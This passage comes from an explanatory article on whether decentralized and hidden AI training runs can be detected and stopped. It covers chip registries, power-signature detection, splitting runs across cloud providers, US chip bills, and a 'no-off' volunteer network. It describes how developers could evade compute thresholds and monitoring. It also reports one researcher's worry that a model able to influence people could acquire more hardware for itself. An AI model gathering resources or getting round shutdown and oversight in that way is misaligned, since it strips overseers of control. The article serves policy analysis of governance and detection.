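Epoch also looked at earlier projects to judge how much hardware a decentralized project could attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4×10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. At that rate, it would perform about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the European threshold. Covenant-72B's network performed about 7×10^16 FLOP per second, based on Lidin and colleagues' settings. (Epoch gives 9×10^17 for the same network, but at that speed the run would have taken six days instead of nearly three months.) Folding@home is the best evidence that volunteers can supply enough computing power, but its computers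 worked on separate small problems, which is much easier than training one model together.

Bitcoin is the more optimistic comparison. Epoch valued its mining equipment at $30 billion, enough to build an AI data center that could train a model with 3×10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's chips can't train models, but Bitcoin shows that people will buy enormous amounts of hardware for a decentralized network if it pays them well. An AI network would need a comparable source of income, and much of its equipment would probably end up in large, conspicuous facilities, as Bitcoin's has.

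Epoch estimated that the world's stock of AI chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, and it has surely grown since. The largest data centers each held less than 2% of that total. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 4,000 H100s, or less than 0.03% of the stock. If even that small a share escaped the registry, it could supply a run that would otherwise require 14,000 well-equipped machines belonging to members of the public.

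A run can cross a legal threshold long before it matches the frontier. Covenant-72B's training compute would have to grow 21-fold to reach 10^25 FLOP. If compute grew fivefold a year from March 2026, it would reach that level in early 2028 and 10^26 FLOP in mid-2029. Pluralis-8B's training compute would have to grow about 325-fold to reach 10^25 FLOP, which would take until about 2030 at the same rate.

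## How could such a run be detected or stopped?

Authorities would have a fair chance of detecting a private developer that trained a large model at hidden sites, because its purchases, staff and buildings would leave evidence. They would have a much worse chance of detecting a run by a government that was protecting its own sites. An open volunteer network is easy to find because it recruits in public, but it may be hard to stop.

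### One operator with many small sites

A developer could spread thousands of unregistered data-center AI chips over many small sites. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a huge data center, but a small site doesn't use enough power or give off enough heat to stand out. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) used simulations to show that a well-funded developer could exceed existing compute thresholds using sites below the proposed reporting sizes, though at extra cost.

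Monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to help. Encryption hides the content of most traffic, and the amount of data each site has to exchange is no longer unusual for a household.

Power meters are more promising, but only at sites that inspectors already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data center whose operator claimed to run only finished models. Training makes power use rise and fall rhythmically, and the paper's method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also caught at least 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day. In small-scale tests, that disguise multiplied the compute needed for training by 1.9 to 3.7.

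Authorities have to trace chips, money or people to find an unknown site. A registry could track chips from the factory onward. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so inspectors could count the chips leaving each plant and hold the last recorded owner responsible for any that disappeared. A distributed run also needs extra chips, which makes it harder to hide from a registry. But millions of chips are already in use, and inspectors could never be sure that their owners had registered them all.

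Location verification checks whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 km away, and several servers together can narrow down its position. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Network delays make the result less precise, so the method is better at showing that a chip has left the country than at finding the building it is in. Thousands of chips failing to respond would also be a warning sign. Many older chips lack the necessary firmware.

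Governments could also require owners to register smaller clusters. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman recommends adding a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s, because a site's memory determines how large a model it can hold. Rahman estimates that a hidden developer would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. A rich developer could still afford that, but would have more sites to staff and supply.

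The people who buy, install and maintain the equipment for such a run could report it. A whistleblower program encourages this by paying them a share of any fine and protecting them from retaliation. It needs no new chips or other new technology.

Short-notice inspections let officials look at a suspected site before the owner can move anything. Rahman cites US and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities as a precedent. Those inspections covered sites that each country had declared, but inspectors would first have to find a hidden training site.

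Financial and procurement records may reveal such a run. The hardware costs millions to billions of dollars, and auditors can trace small purchases back to the same buyer, as money laundering investigators do.

### How well would these measures work?

Rahman rated most of the measures, assuming that governments put them into practice.

| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others |
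|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower program | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These are Rahman's judgments, and the simulations did not test them. Rahman recommends the first four measures and rejects the last two. Limits on internet speed would work only if they slowed everyone's connection.

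Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious about whistleblower programs. They consider these programs simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. They say the same of intelligence agencies' work, which depends less on the other side's cooperation. They expect that states could also get around monitoring devices on or near the chips until researchers make substantial progress.

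Rahman says the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on much the same combination of chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowers. This overlap only weakly supports the ratings, because Rahman and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Scher gave feedback on Rahman's paper.

### Why more sites mean more exposure

If each site has an independent 1% chance of discovery during the run, the chance that authorities find at least one of n sites is

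1 − 0.99^n

This gives 10% for 10 sites, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure.

The sites probably wouldn't be independent, since they would share an owner, some suppliers and perhaps a government's protection. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator has enough protection to keep every site hidden, and that each site otherwise has a 2% chance of discovery. Each site's overall chance of discovery is still 1%, but the chance of finding at least one of 100 sites is now 43%, and it never exceeds 50% however many sites there are. But a shared supplier's records can reveal all the sites it supplied.

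Finding one site may not expose the run either. Rahman warns in the introduction that a regulator might be unable to prove that a site belongs to a larger operation, but says in the appendix that inspecting a single site can yield evidence of the rest. The outcome depends on what inspectors find there. If only one in five discovered sites led to the others, the chance of exposing the run in the original calculation would fall to 18% for 100 sites and 45% for 300. Some training methods can also continue after losing a site, so Rahman advises inspectors to coordinate their visits across the suspected network.

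If the law requires every data-center chip to be registered, an unregistered chip is a violation, and inspectors can pursue its owner without proving what the chip was used for. But a small site may be legal if the law only requires large clusters to register.

### Chip tracking and whistleblower bills in the United States

Two bills in the US Congress would introduce some of these measures, though their purpose is to stop chip smuggling to China. One, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*. By November, senators were considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate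 Banking Committee had backed a group of chip measures for the defense bill. The final text was due later that month.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said the company had privately told him it could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

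The bill would leave large gaps. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers only chips that are exported or transferred abroad. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose among several methods. One is "periodic" audits, but Rehman objects that owners could move chips before an audit they expected. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, notes that the bill's text rules out any reading that requires a kill switch, so the law would help locate chips but not turn them off.

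The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal exports with 10% to 30% of the resulting fine, if the fine exceeds $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April. Rahman suggests a similar reward program for people who report unauthorized training runs.

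### A run divided among cloud providers

Compute structuring limits what each cloud provider can see. If a developer divides a run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP equally among four providers, each sees 3×10^24, less than a third of the European threshold. The model still exceeds the threshold, which applies to all the compute that goes into it.

Providers already record the type of chip and the hours of use for billing, and they can measure power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software trained on such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody had systematically tested it on customers trying to fool it, and its accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers. A provider may therefore notice training on its own hardware but not know how large the whole run is.

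Each provider would have to verify its customers' identities, including who ultimately owns a company, and keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours so that an authority could add up the parts of a run split across providers. Providers could report customers who reached a set fraction of the threshold, without looking at their code or data. The fraction would have to be low enough to catch a run split into several pieces.

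Kryś and colleagues also suggest monitoring how much data rented chips exchange and with which internet addresses. Regular traffic between large groups of chips at two providers might indicate a shared run. This is more practical than searching all internet traffic, because each provider needs to watch only its own large customers. However, Kryś and colleagues expect that customers could mask the pattern.

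Banks face a similar problem with customers who split large cash deposits to avoid reports to the government. US law makes that splitting a crime in itself, and a law on compute could do the same. Such a law would not reach a provider in a country that refused to share its records. Progress has also been slow. A 2023 US executive order called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

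### An open volunteer network

The organizers of a volunteer network have to tell strangers how to join, so regulators can read their plans and even join the network themselves. Regulators can also estimate the network's computing power from the number and type of machines taking part, but stopping it could be much harder than detecting it.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a future network in which participants jointly train and run a model in return for partial ownership. Nobody could switch off such a network the way a data center's managers can cut its power. The model would keep running as long as the remaining machines had enough capacity to hold it. It would stop only if nearly all the participants left within a short time and no newcomers replaced them.

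If the model earns more as it becomes more capable, participants are less likely to leave because they would give up more income, and outsiders have more reason to join. Long also worries that a model able to influence people could get more hardware for itself.

Outsiders might still disrupt training by joining the network and contributing bad updates. This would be expensive, and it would stop working if the network could check every contribution with little computation. In that case, Long writes, physical intervention such as cutting communications might be the only option.

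Long nevertheless believes that such networks would reduce the overall risk from AI, because the training data and methods would be public, control would be shared, and no participant could copy the complete model. Long works for Pluralis Research, which develops this technology. The argument depends on a way to prevent copying, which the 2024 paper left for later work. Shared control might stop one participant from misusing the model, but it would also make the model harder for a government to halt.

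The networks behind the largest runs so far are much easier to stop. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B on its own machines, so it could have ended the run by switching them off. Covenant-72B also had a company in charge. Each participant's B200s exceeded both the 16-H100 limit and Rahman's proposed memory limit, so every participant would have had to register. In a network of home computers with gaming cards, each machine would fall below both limits.

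### Monitoring consumer hardware

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* offers three fallbacks in case large-scale training on consumer chips becomes practical. The first is to find and monitor data centers. This would work against a warehouse full of gaming cards, but not against a network of homes, which has no data center.

The second approach is to regulate the high-capacity switches that connect chips. This has become much less useful since 2023, because newer training methods need far less bandwidth. A related proposal would limit chips to 1 gigabyte per second when they communicate outside an approved group. That is 8 gigabits per second, more than Google DeepMind used to train a model across four regions. Rahman expects a restriction of this kind to block distributed training, but the limit would have to be much lower to do so.

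The third fallback is to retrofit consumer chips with monitoring features. Someone would first have to find the cards, millions of which are in private homes. Shavit argues that enforcing rules on small-scale AI use through hardware would require "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which he considers ethically unacceptable. A government could respect that objection by monitoring only businesses with large collections of cards, but this would miss a volunteer network of individual owners.

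### How serious is the problem?

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different sizes of run in mind. In late 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that thresholds were a poor basis for lasting regulation. If cloud providers check only customers above a certain limit, evaders who know the limit can split a run into parts that fall below it. Pooling the providers' records would largely solve this problem, but not the newsletter's other objection, that better algorithms let small models match older large ones, so any fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to capability.

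Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that fears about decentralized training are overstated. They said that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, and that governments can track those companies' chip purchases. The article adds that laying fiber-optic cables between hidden sites would require conspicuous construction. These arguments are persuasive for the largest runs, but less so for runs near the European threshold, which need only a few thousand chips. Covenant-72B was also trained without new cables. The article warns that reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder.

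Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls still matter because the new methods let developers combine chips in new ways but don't reduce the number they need. The efficiency penalty strengthens their case. But as Hyperdimensional points out, export controls give Chinese developers a reason to improve these methods. The controls also don't cover chips that a developer can buy legally at home.

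The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, whom Ansari cites, objects more broadly that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing, and that governing it is unrealistic because it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Chip registries are far less ambitious, since they cover specialized chips from a small number of factories. Mueller's objection would be stronger if consumer devices could replace those chips. Ansari warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. No known run on mostly consumer hardware has come close to the European threshold.
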